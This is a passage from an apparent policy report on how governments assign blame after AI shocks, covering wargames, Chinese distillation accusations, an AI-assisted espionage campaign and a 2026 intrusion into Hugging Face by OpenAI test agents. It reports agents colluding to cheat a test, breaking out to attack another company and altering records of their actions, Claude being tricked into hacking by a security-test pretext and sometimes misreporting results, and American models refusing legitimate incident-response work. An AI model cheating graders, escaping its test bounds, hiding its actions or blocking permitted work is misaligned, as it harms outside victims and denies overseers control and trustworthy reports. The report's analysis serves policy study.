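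The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise the think tank held in April 2025. The scenario began with unclear intelligence about a loss of control at an advanced AI laboratory, then added signs of foreign interference and the possibility that China had AGI. The account doesn't record which explanation the players settled on. One player, Peter Huang, remarked that there was no plan or manual for any of it.

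In a July 2026 game, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had an AI agent play China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes members of Congress from both parties defending American ports, railways and logistics software against the agent, which was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. China was the attacker from the start, and the rules let players only attack or defend, so they could not discover a shared danger.

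Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding, who organized the game, explained their reasons for holding it by citing a speech by Xi Jinping about leading the world in AI. They also cited OpenAI's disclosure that month that models under test had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Their case for preparing against a Chinese attack was thus based partly on an accident at an American laboratory.

If a government hides an AI accident, other governments may never hear of it and so cannot treat it as a warning. In Red Horizon, a 2018 crisis exercise described in the Davis Center's *race against ai inside red horizon*, the American team came close to starting a nuclear war because of its own AI. The Chinese, Russian and NATO teams learned of this only at the final debriefing.

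### German, Dutch and French officials

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which European officials faced a crisis with a very different culprit. Germany, the Netherlands and France were each the site of one exercise, in which fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe designed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

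In the scenario, the players' own government has funded and publicly supported the company that makes FlowGPT, an advanced model that criminals are using for large-scale cyberattacks. The government can pressure the company, but then a rival developer releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and pressuring one company no longer solves the problem.

The officials spent much of their time discussing whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis and how to deal with the company. This was a rare case in which blame fell at home, and it was uncomfortable even in a game. Acting against the company would mean admitting that the government had supervised it badly, and could damage an industry the country wanted. The officials also had to rely on the company's own assessment of the risks.

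The officials debated whether to share information about the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. They thought international cooperation was necessary because the models crossed borders, but found negotiation too slow once the crisis had begun. The American players in Robot Insurgency had reached a similar conclusion, which supports the view that shared rules or channels need to exist before a crisis.

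The organizers gave the Europeans criminals and a domestic company to worry about, and gave the Americans reasons to suspect China, so the exercises don't show that Europeans see AI itself as the problem while Americans see China. Americans might have discussed FlowGPT in the same way as the Europeans did, and Germans might have treated an attack by a Russian AI as an act of war. Running the same scenario in Washington and Berlin would help to show how much the responses depend on the country and how much on the scenario.

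### Chinese participants in Munich

Two experts from Chinese organizations took part in an exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity that works on nuclear and biological dangers, ran the exercise with the conference. The two experts were Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, and Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing company that works on AI safety. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) lists them among 14 participants from government, industry, universities and research groups.

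The scenario is set in Ankovia, an invented country. A virus that shows signs of genetic engineering appears in several of its cities at once and reaches twelve other countries. Within a month, investigators identify the culprits as an Ankovian extremist group that posed as a biotechnology company to buy materials and used AI design tools to alter the virus. A year later there have been more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths.

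The discussion led to the finding that governments need an official international forum to assess such risks and coordinate their responses. Severance and colleagues recommended a global platform for developing good safeguards, national institutes for AI safety and security, and money for research on preventing misuse. These recommendations are the authors' own, and the two Chinese participants may not have agreed to them.

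Cooperation was relatively easy to recommend because the culprits belonged to no great power, came from a fictional country and wanted to kill people everywhere. The participants were also experts speaking for themselves rather than officials under instructions. The exercise suggests that Chinese and American experts can discuss an AI disaster with a culprit tied to neither country, but it gives little evidence of what they would do if one of their countries were accused.

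Unofficial talks cover more of the difficult subjects. According to an article from Xiao's centre, Tsinghua CISS, Chinese and American specialists have quietly continued to discuss loss of control, AI cyberattacks and biological risks, partly to agree on what the terms mean. A joint exercise would test that understanding further. No published exercise seems to have had current Chinese and American officials respond together to a disaster traced to one of their countries.

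### Measures that do not need a culprit

The players in Robot Insurgency looked for "no-regret" measures that they would take no matter who was responsible. They chose to strengthen the cyberdefences of essential services and military communications, cut off data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles. In the second turn, they also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. One group wanted communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised.

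Participants in other exercises had similar ideas. The players in Viral Uplift wanted disease surveillance. The European officials wanted regular reviews of cyberdefences, agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, and independent experts who could evaluate a model. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) likewise recommends stronger infrastructure, more AI expertise in government and more wargames.

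Planners can organize this work by type of crisis instead of by enemy. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) classifies crises by six criteria, including whether anyone intended the outcome, whether the AI acted without human approval, and whether the person or group using it had the authority to do so. The culprit's nationality is not one of the six. The scheme distinguishes cyberattacks by intent, the AI's autonomy and how widely available the capability is, but it leaves out intent for loss of control.

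Such measures are politically attractive after a disaster that nobody can trace, because ministers can act without accusing anyone or waiting for another government to agree. They fit neither column of the earlier table of responses, since most protect one country without threatening another. A RAND paper (2026) argues that AI accidents and misuse may become a permanent part of life, so the value of AI will depend partly on how much benefit is left after paying for the damage.

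Even when a government can act without identifying a culprit, it may need cooperation from abroad. The players in Robot Insurgency pointed out that many of the robots they wanted to shut down might be imports, so the government would need help from foreign manufacturers. Chinese companies make a large share of the world's drones. A government that had already blamed China might find those companies unwilling to help, or might not trust their help.

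Some defensive steps could also look threatening to other states. If the United States suddenly secured its military communications during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese commanders might think it was preparing to fight. Warning China through an existing channel could reduce that risk. None of these measures makes a laboratory less likely to lose control of its next AI system.

### Survey experiments on blame

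Survey experiments could provide the control condition that the exercises lack, as they have for cyberattacks. No published experiment seems to have varied which state was to blame for an AI accident or attack and measured support for retaliation or cooperation. A good one would describe the same deaths to every respondent, but randomly vary whether the source was American, British, Chinese or unknown, and separately whether the harm was intended. It would then ask separately about sanctions, faster AI development at home and shared limits, because a respondent might want all three.

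The closest experiments do not test blame on a rival state. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) begins with a story about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user and saw it as more of a cause of the losses. They mostly cited the AI's wrongful act and what each party had intended or could have foreseen. This offers some support for the idea that people can receive less blame when their AI acts by itself. But the user in the story was an ordinary person with a harmless aim, and a foreign army would probably get much less sympathy.

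*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. The researchers varied how much independence a military system had and measured how far participants blamed drone operators for mistakes that killed civilians. The operators were on the participants' own side, so the experiments concern responsibility within a country's armed forces.

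Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* They told some participants that the enemy was a terrorist group and others that it was an aggressive state. The difference had no significant effect on support for using autonomous weapons. This is a small reason not to assume that the enemy's identity changes every opinion about AI, but a generic aggressive state differs from a named rival that has just killed people.

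Public opinion in the two leading AI powers also differs from opinion elsewhere. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, finds that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom prefer international to national regulation of AI, while Chinese respondents prefer national regulation and Americans show no clear preference. Respondents who saw AI as riskier were more likely to put safety ahead of innovation. Those who favoured solving global problems together, even if it meant giving up some sovereignty, were more likely to want international rules. These are correlations, and the survey did not follow a disaster. But they suggest that a frightening accident could make Americans want stricter AI rules without making them any keener to share those rules with China.

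## AI shocks blamed on hostile states, 2025 and 2026

Four real events since January 2025 can be used to check the exercises, although none killed anyone. In two of them, a Chinese company released an AI model much better than Americans had expected. The nearest precedent for these capability shocks is Sputnik. The other two were a spying campaign and a huge theft, which investigators blamed on hackers working for China and North Korea.

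### DeepSeek and the charge of copying

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that performed about as well as OpenAI's best on hard problems. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for R1's base model at about $5.6 million, far less than American companies were spending. On 27 January, Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value.

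A week into his second term, Donald Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, but added that cheaper AI could be good. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. Distillation means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers.

The first measures were modest. The US Navy, NASA, Texas and several friendly governments, including Australia's and Taiwan's, barred DeepSeek's app from official devices, mainly because it sent users' data to China. China's foreign ministry objected that the bans stretched the idea of national security, and said the Chinese government never asked companies to collect data illegally. In April the administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export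 controls. Members of both parties had urged it to do so after DeepSeek released R1. The administration let the sales resume that summer.

American companies continued to accuse DeepSeek of copying their models after the alarm on the stock market had passed. Defense One (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek was still trying to copy its models.

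In April the government took up the complaint. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, blamed foreign entities "principally based in China" in a memo (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusation a "slanderous smear" (AFP, *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'*, 2026). The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a bill to list the companies responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. In June the president ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect it from Chinese distillation (The Next Web, *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*).

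### Kimi K3 and a possible ban

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The company said only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall, and promised to let anyone download Kimi K3. American technology shares fell again. Four days later the news site Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration wanted to discourage or stop American companies from using Chinese models.

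Most of the proposals were older than K3. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of the Axios report, the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List in 2025, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology. According to *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), a fuller account of the same report by the Chinese news site 观察者网, the department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, but officials who feared stifling innovation stopped them. The White House had also considered letting companies use Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for leaked data.

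Sriram Krishnan, an adviser who favoured open markets, had left the White House by July 2026. One source told Axios that every three to five months a leading laboratory or one of its allies asked the government to ban open models.

This resembles Kingdon's picture of people who have a solution and are waiting for a problem, and it is a reason to doubt that fear of China was the only motive. The leading American laboratories sell access to models that nobody else can download, and K3 was a cheaper competitor.

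On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had used Nvidia chips in Thailand that American rules bar Chinese companies from buying, and had distilled Claude Fable to build K3 (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Nvidia's chief executive said that America should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. A ban might not work, because people can copy a model's weights once the developer has published them (Uko, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). Chinese experts in the state newspaper Global Times attributed the talk of a ban to American anxiety about losing a monopoly (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*).

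China was competing too. The day after Moonshot's announcement, Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", promoted a new China-led AI body, and called for AI to stay under human control. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that both governments were preoccupied with who may have powerful AI and paid too little attention to what it can do. A ban on Chinese models would not have stopped the intrusion at Hugging Face that same month, because the developer, chips and data centre involved were all American.

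The most detailed accusation came on 8 September in a joint advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and described which American models each had distilled and how it had disguised its requests. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* puts the number of models Moonshot distilled at 18. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's cost figure of 5.6 million dollars, saying it left out the cost of the data the company had extracted from American models.

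The advisory is specific about the systems and the companies but much less definite about the Chinese state. It states that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls well short of accusing Beijing of giving the orders. Politicians who speak of China copying American AI usually leave out that caution.

AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that China's Commerce Ministry replied that companies everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue as an excuse to suppress Chinese firms. The complaint about double standards has some merit, since artists, authors and news organizations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. China's foreign ministry also called for more cooperation, and Trump and Xi still met later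 that month.

Accusing a Chinese company of copying American models changes the lesson that people draw from a capability shock. If the company matched those models by its own efforts, American export controls have not worked very well and the American lead is small. If it copied them, the lead is real and the remedy is to guard American models more closely. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, took the second, more comforting view on the day of the advisory, saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Few Americans were as calm about Sputnik. But a government that shares his view still sees a rival as the threat and denying it technology as the answer, and it has no particular reason to ask whether K3 is dangerous.

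### A Chinese group using an American model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organizations. Two months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it said the hackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and got into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers had tricked Claude into treating the job as a legitimate security test. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. The day after its announcement, Anthropic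 corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the campaign but did not at first explain how it had identified the hackers, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for studying dangerous capabilities, gave Congress some reasons that December, according to the official record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said the hackers had reached Claude through a sophisticated network that hid their location, and technical evidence from that network pointed to China. Their targets matched those that Chinese spies were known to pursue. The hackers also kept Chinese office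 hours, stopped for lunch and took Chinese national holidays off.

The hackers' office hours and holidays suggest that they were working in China, but don't show who they were working for, and a patient impostor could imitate that schedule. The network and the choice of targets are better evidence, though Graham described both only in general terms. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Graham argued for them in the same testimony, but that is not a reason to think the attribution is wrong. Anthropic could see the hackers' accounts and instructions, but outsiders could not, so they have to take much of its conclusion on trust.

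Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless and added that China opposes hacking (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025).

Anthropic closed the accounts, informed the authorities and some of the victims, and improved its detection of such attacks. On 26 November Republican leaders on the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic, Google and a quantum security company to testify (*Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). The hearing on 17 December covered cloud computing and quantum computers as well as AI.

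Members of both parties named China as the threat. Josh Brecheen, a Republican chairman, called it "our most significant cyber threat actor", and Shri Thanedar, a senior Democrat, described it in nearly the same terms. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that Andy Ogles, the other chairman, said that "this is about national security" and that the aim was not to slow innovation.

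Graham asked for more government testing of new models, closer sharing of intelligence between laboratories and the government, and better AI tools for defenders. Of these proposals, testing came closest to treating the technology itself as a danger, because it would apply to any powerful American model, whoever might misuse it. Graham combined the call for testing with an appeal for the United States and its allies to keep their lead.

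### Why it led to little more than a hearing

The simplest explanation is that the public could not see any harm. Nobody lost power or water, and Anthropic did not name the organizations the hackers broke into. Digital Spirits' newsletter essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* criticizes a "sleepy" hearing but accepts that the absence of visible harm might excuse the lack of urgency, as might Claude's continued need for human help.

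The essay describes another case that makes the excuse less convincing. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. American policymakers paid even less attention to it. But the victims were foreign and stolen records are hard to see, so we cannot infer from the comparison how Washington would have reacted to visible damage at home.

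Digital Spirits suggests that presentation may matter more, with incidents getting attention when companies with authority insist on their importance. This may explain the neglect of the Mexican attacks, whose details came mostly from smaller security firms. The explanation does not fit GTG-1002, which Anthropic publicized with a full report and which reached front pages.

Because the model was American, a response aimed at China was awkward. The United States usually responds to Chinese AI by denying China chips or software, but Anthropic already refused to offer Claude in China, and the hackers had used it anyway. Graham told Congress that they had "misused an American model running on American infrastructure". The committee's leaders showed little interest in the obvious alternative of putting more obligations on American developers, and stressed in their letters that the attack had succeeded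 even though Anthropic had strong safeguards.

Anthropic probably faced fewer hard questions because the campaign was blamed on China and because the company chose to disclose it. OpenAI had no foreign attacker to blame for the Hugging Face intrusion, and within weeks it faced demands from leaders of a House subcommittee and from fifteen state attorneys general.

The best explanation, though, is that governments spy on each other and regard it as normal, which is why James Clapper could half admire the 2015 theft of personnel records. GTG-1002 was after the same kind of information as earlier Chinese hackers, and officials already had a routine for dealing with them. A bill to create a task force on Chinese state hackers had gone through the same House committee in April 2025, seven months before the announcement. Many members must have seen GTG-1002 as another case of a familiar problem,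 which would explain why even those who sounded alarmed proposed so little that was new.

Trump's trade truce with China also gave him little reason to start a quarrel about spying. He and Xi had agreed the truce at the end of October 2025. On 8 December, less than four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Thanedar called this "extremely shocking" at the hearing nine days later.

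### The theft from Binance

On about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than 6.3 billion dollars from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea within about two days, much faster than it did after the attack on Sony Pictures. According to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), the FBI linked the theft to hackers it calls TraderTraitor, whom it also blames for stealing 1.4 billion dollars from another exchange in 2025.

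The FBI published the cryptocurrency addresses that held the stolen money, which let other companies trace the money but did not prove who controlled the addresses. Experts found the attribution to North Korea easy to believe because of its long record of such thefts. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that *Newsweek* asked North Korea's mission to the United Nations for comment. North Korea has denied earlier accusations of hacking.

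According to Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of the company's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the rest of the attack needed no AI. The research company Elliptic said that even the laundering, which moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, was probably ordinary automation supervised by humans.

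American officials responded as they would to any large theft by North Korea. They helped freeze some of the money, and about $3 billion was soon out of the thieves' reach. They also asked the industry to block transactions with the rest. Binance closed for several days and covered the losses from its reserves. None of these measures had anything to do with AI, which was reasonable if Segal is right, and most people saw the theft as just another North Korean robbery. Despite its size, it therefore did little to test how governments respond to an AI shock.

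### A response that was already national

The three-part test gives much the same result each time.

| Event | Threat named | To be protected | Measures taken or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek R1, January 2025** | A Chinese company and China's progress | American industry and official data | Bans on official devices, brief chip limits, charges of copying |
| **GTG-1002, November 2025** | Chinese state hackers | American networks | A hearing, stronger defences |
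| **Kimi K3, July 2026** | Chinese companies | American technology and the American lead | Charges of copying, possible limits on Chinese models |
| **Binance, October 2026** | North Korean hackers | The cryptocurrency industry | Frozen funds, blocked addresses |

The United States already viewed AI in national terms before these events. It had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 23 January 2025, four days before Nvidia's shares fell, Trump signed an order that made it national policy to enhance America's "global AI dominance". Officials drafted limits on Chinese models a year before K3, and the White House accused China of copying three months before K3.

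The capability shocks gave these ideas more urgency and more supporters. In January 2025 one presidential adviser made the charge of copying in a remark, and by September 2026 three security agencies were making it in a joint advisory. Some of this added support reflects better evidence, since the companies had spent the months in between tracing accounts. K3 also reopened the argument over a ban, which opponents had won in 2025.

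The national view did not lead to consistently tough measures. The administration relaxed its chip controls twice in 2025, after R1 and after GTG-1002. Commercial interests restrained the administration more than any sense of common danger did. Nvidia wanted to sell chips, and American start-ups wanted cheap models. Chatham House cites an estimate that about 80 per cent of start-ups that use open models rely on Chinese ones.

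Kreps's findings suggest that a deadly attack might outweigh those interests, but these four events caused only financial losses and stolen information. The sample is also biased, because it includes only events that someone blamed on a hostile state or saw as a hostile state's success. That makes GTG-1002 the most revealing of the four. The AI that did most of the hacking was American, so legislators could choose whom to blame, and most of them talked about China.

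## Accidents in AI laboratories and the Hugging Face intrusion, 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another American company, Hugging Face. The break-in resembles the version of the invented blackout in which agents escape from a laboratory's test and continue their task on real equipment, although nobody died or lost power. The attack also went unattributed for five days, during which Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was.

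### From an unknown intruder to OpenAI

Hugging Face, based in New York, runs a site where developers store and share AI models and datasets. Its investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions the intruder took from 9 to 13 July, according to a company timeline that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes (Schneier 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. The agent had reached some internal datasets and stolen passwords and access keys, but the company found no tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and brought in outside specialists, but did not yet know which model the agent used.

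OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether it was one of the victims. The programmer Simon Willison pieced together this timeline from a talk OpenAI gave in August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating suspicious activity in its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen login details that its investigators had found. OpenAI learned that the intruder was its own when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the login details because the intruder had used them.

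On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible for the intrusion. The models had been taking a test of hacking skill with some of their safeguards turned off, and had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had used four accounts on other companies' services in the process.

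This settled who was responsible, and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, accepted OpenAI's account of its intent the same day. He said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's later timeline suggests that the company did not know about the attack for about nine of the ten days before it told Hugging Face. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, suggests concealment. Not knowing is less dishonest than concealment but hardly more reassuring, since nobody at OpenAI noticed that hundreds of its agents were attacking another company.

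### The two reports of 26 August

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, traced most of the intrusion to the unreleased research model and called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. OpenAI admitted that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July had not understood what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI also found its training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour.

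Two outside groups, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of them, published a separate report the same day. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, says that about 1,200 agents had been helping one another cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason they gave was to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

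OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents had written down as they worked. Outsiders could therefore read why agents had joined in, whereas governments usually have to infer intent. No earlier case offers this kind of evidence. Some agents had tried to alter the records of what they had done, but the investigators saw no sign that any had changed the transcripts.

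OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, which covered 7 to 13 July and left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got, and how good OpenAI's own inquiry was. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The outside evidence is therefore good on how the agents behaved that week, but the public mostly relies on the company's account for what happened before and after it, and for who at OpenAI knew what.

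### Five days without a culprit

Between 16 and 21 July, people could have suspected almost anyone of the attack. Hugging Face thought the agent might be running on a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model. Delangue told Fortune on 20 July that his company had probably stopped the attack before the "initiating humans" joined in (Forlini 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He had reasonably assumed that a person intended the attack.

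Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had looked through cybersecurity datasets rather than anything a thief could sell. This would fit either an AI agent looking for the answers to a test or a spy.

No official or prominent commentator seems to have blamed a foreign state during those five days. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the day before OpenAI's statement, mentioned state hackers only to say that they and criminals were starting to build such tools. By contrast, the anthrax letters in the autumn of 2001 soon raised suspicions of Iraq, and all four groups of players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise immediately argued about who was responsible.

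This hardly counts as restraint. Hugging Face had lost only some passwords and test answers, whereas the players in the exercise had to explain the deaths of 26 Americans. The culprit was also unknown for only a short time, which included a weekend. If politicians had wanted a foreign suspect, they could have pointed to China, because Hugging Face had mentioned an unrestricted open-weight model and the best of those are Chinese. They would have been wrong about which model, company and country were responsible.

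China came into the discussion anyway, because Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the intrusion. It had first tried to analyse its logs with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own computers.

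David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, seized on this, writing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble, and that "We're only making ourselves less competitive." People in Washington were already worrying about Chinese models because Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 on the same day as Hugging Face's disclosure. The attack was used to argue for loosening American safeguards before anyone knew that the AI agent behind it was American and had been running with its safeguards reduced.

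### American anger at an American company

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's statement, Michael Kratsios of the White House publicly accused Moonshot of copying an American model. He was much quieter about OpenAI. A White House official said on 23 July that Kratsios had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

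Members of Congress were more active. Within days, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. According to a news report on Lieu's official website, the act would let officials order companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk.

On 31 July the two leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, the Republican Andy Ogles and the Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they asked how the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and why the company had apparently failed to notice in time. Ogles had talked about national security at the hearing on GTG-1002, but the letter mentions China only in the headline of a news article cited in a footnote.

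Fifteen Republican state attorneys general accused OpenAI of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" in a letter dated 3 August and said it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to keep eleven kinds of records, protect any employee who reported wrongdoing, and stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. Alabama followed with a subpoena on 21 August, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

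The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop testing, though not permanently. Stopping could backfire, because OpenAI runs such tests to find out how dangerous its models are before it releases them. But tests that attack real companies can harm the public they are meant to protect.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration the same day (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They called the escape a "dramatic example" of the risks of advanced AI, but most of their letter concerns competition with China. They mainly complained that the government had restricted two Anthropic models in June without explanation, and that unpredictable controls would drive customers towards Chinese models. To support this, they noted that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model during the intrusion because American ones refused to help. They also wanted to reduce the risks from "misalignment in the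 models themselves", meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

In September the language became more alarmed. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI about evidence of a wider campaign by its agents and reports that it had restricted outside auditing (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). The Republican Josh Hawley opened an investigation in the Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He called OpenAI's conduct "reckless", complained that its report had left out important details, and sent it 16 questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also cited three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was greater than 10 per cent.

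| Who responded | Threat named | To be protected | What they did or wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fifteen attorneys general** | OpenAI and products it cannot control | Citizens of their states | Records kept, such tests stopped |
| **Lieu and Moran** | Models that endanger lives or the economy | Human life and the economy | A federal power to shut models down |
| **Five Democratic senators** | Escaping models, erratic controls, Chinese competition | National security and the American lead | A law with clear standards |
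| **Hawley** | A reckless company, and AI that might kill everyone | The American people | A Senate investigation |

Most of these responses fit neither column of the earlier table. The officials blamed a domestic company, so they turned to domestic regulatory tools such as subpoenas and consumer law. Of the officials, Hawley came closest to naming a danger to humanity, and the campaign group Public Citizen wrote of danger to Americans "and people around the world" in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). But none of the officials seems to have asked for an agreement with other countries.

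### What changed after the letters

Most of the letters asked for information. OpenAI responded to one from House Democrats on 31 August but did not hand over the logs they wanted. The office of Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, published a reply calling OpenAI's answer insufficient. Casar had also asked the Speaker of the House for hearings.

The administration's main policy on advanced models was a voluntary framework for examining them before release, which the president had ordered in June, a month before the intrusion. In September it still had no procedure for companies to tell the public about harm done by an unreleased model, as had happened at Hugging Face, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the Black Hat conference that the government was building a network of contacts with industry that could adapt after a breach,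 CyberScoop reported. The network may help the government respond to accidents, but it does little to prevent them.

OpenAI did more than the government required. It locked away the research model, delayed some training and promised stricter isolation for its tests. Gizmodo reported that in August it also paused internal work on Astra, a new model that OpenAI said had played no part in the attack. The pause was brief, and by 9 September Blumenthal was calling GPT-6 Astra the company's newest model and complaining that it was harder to audit than earlier ones.

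### Similar accidents at Anthropic and in Britain

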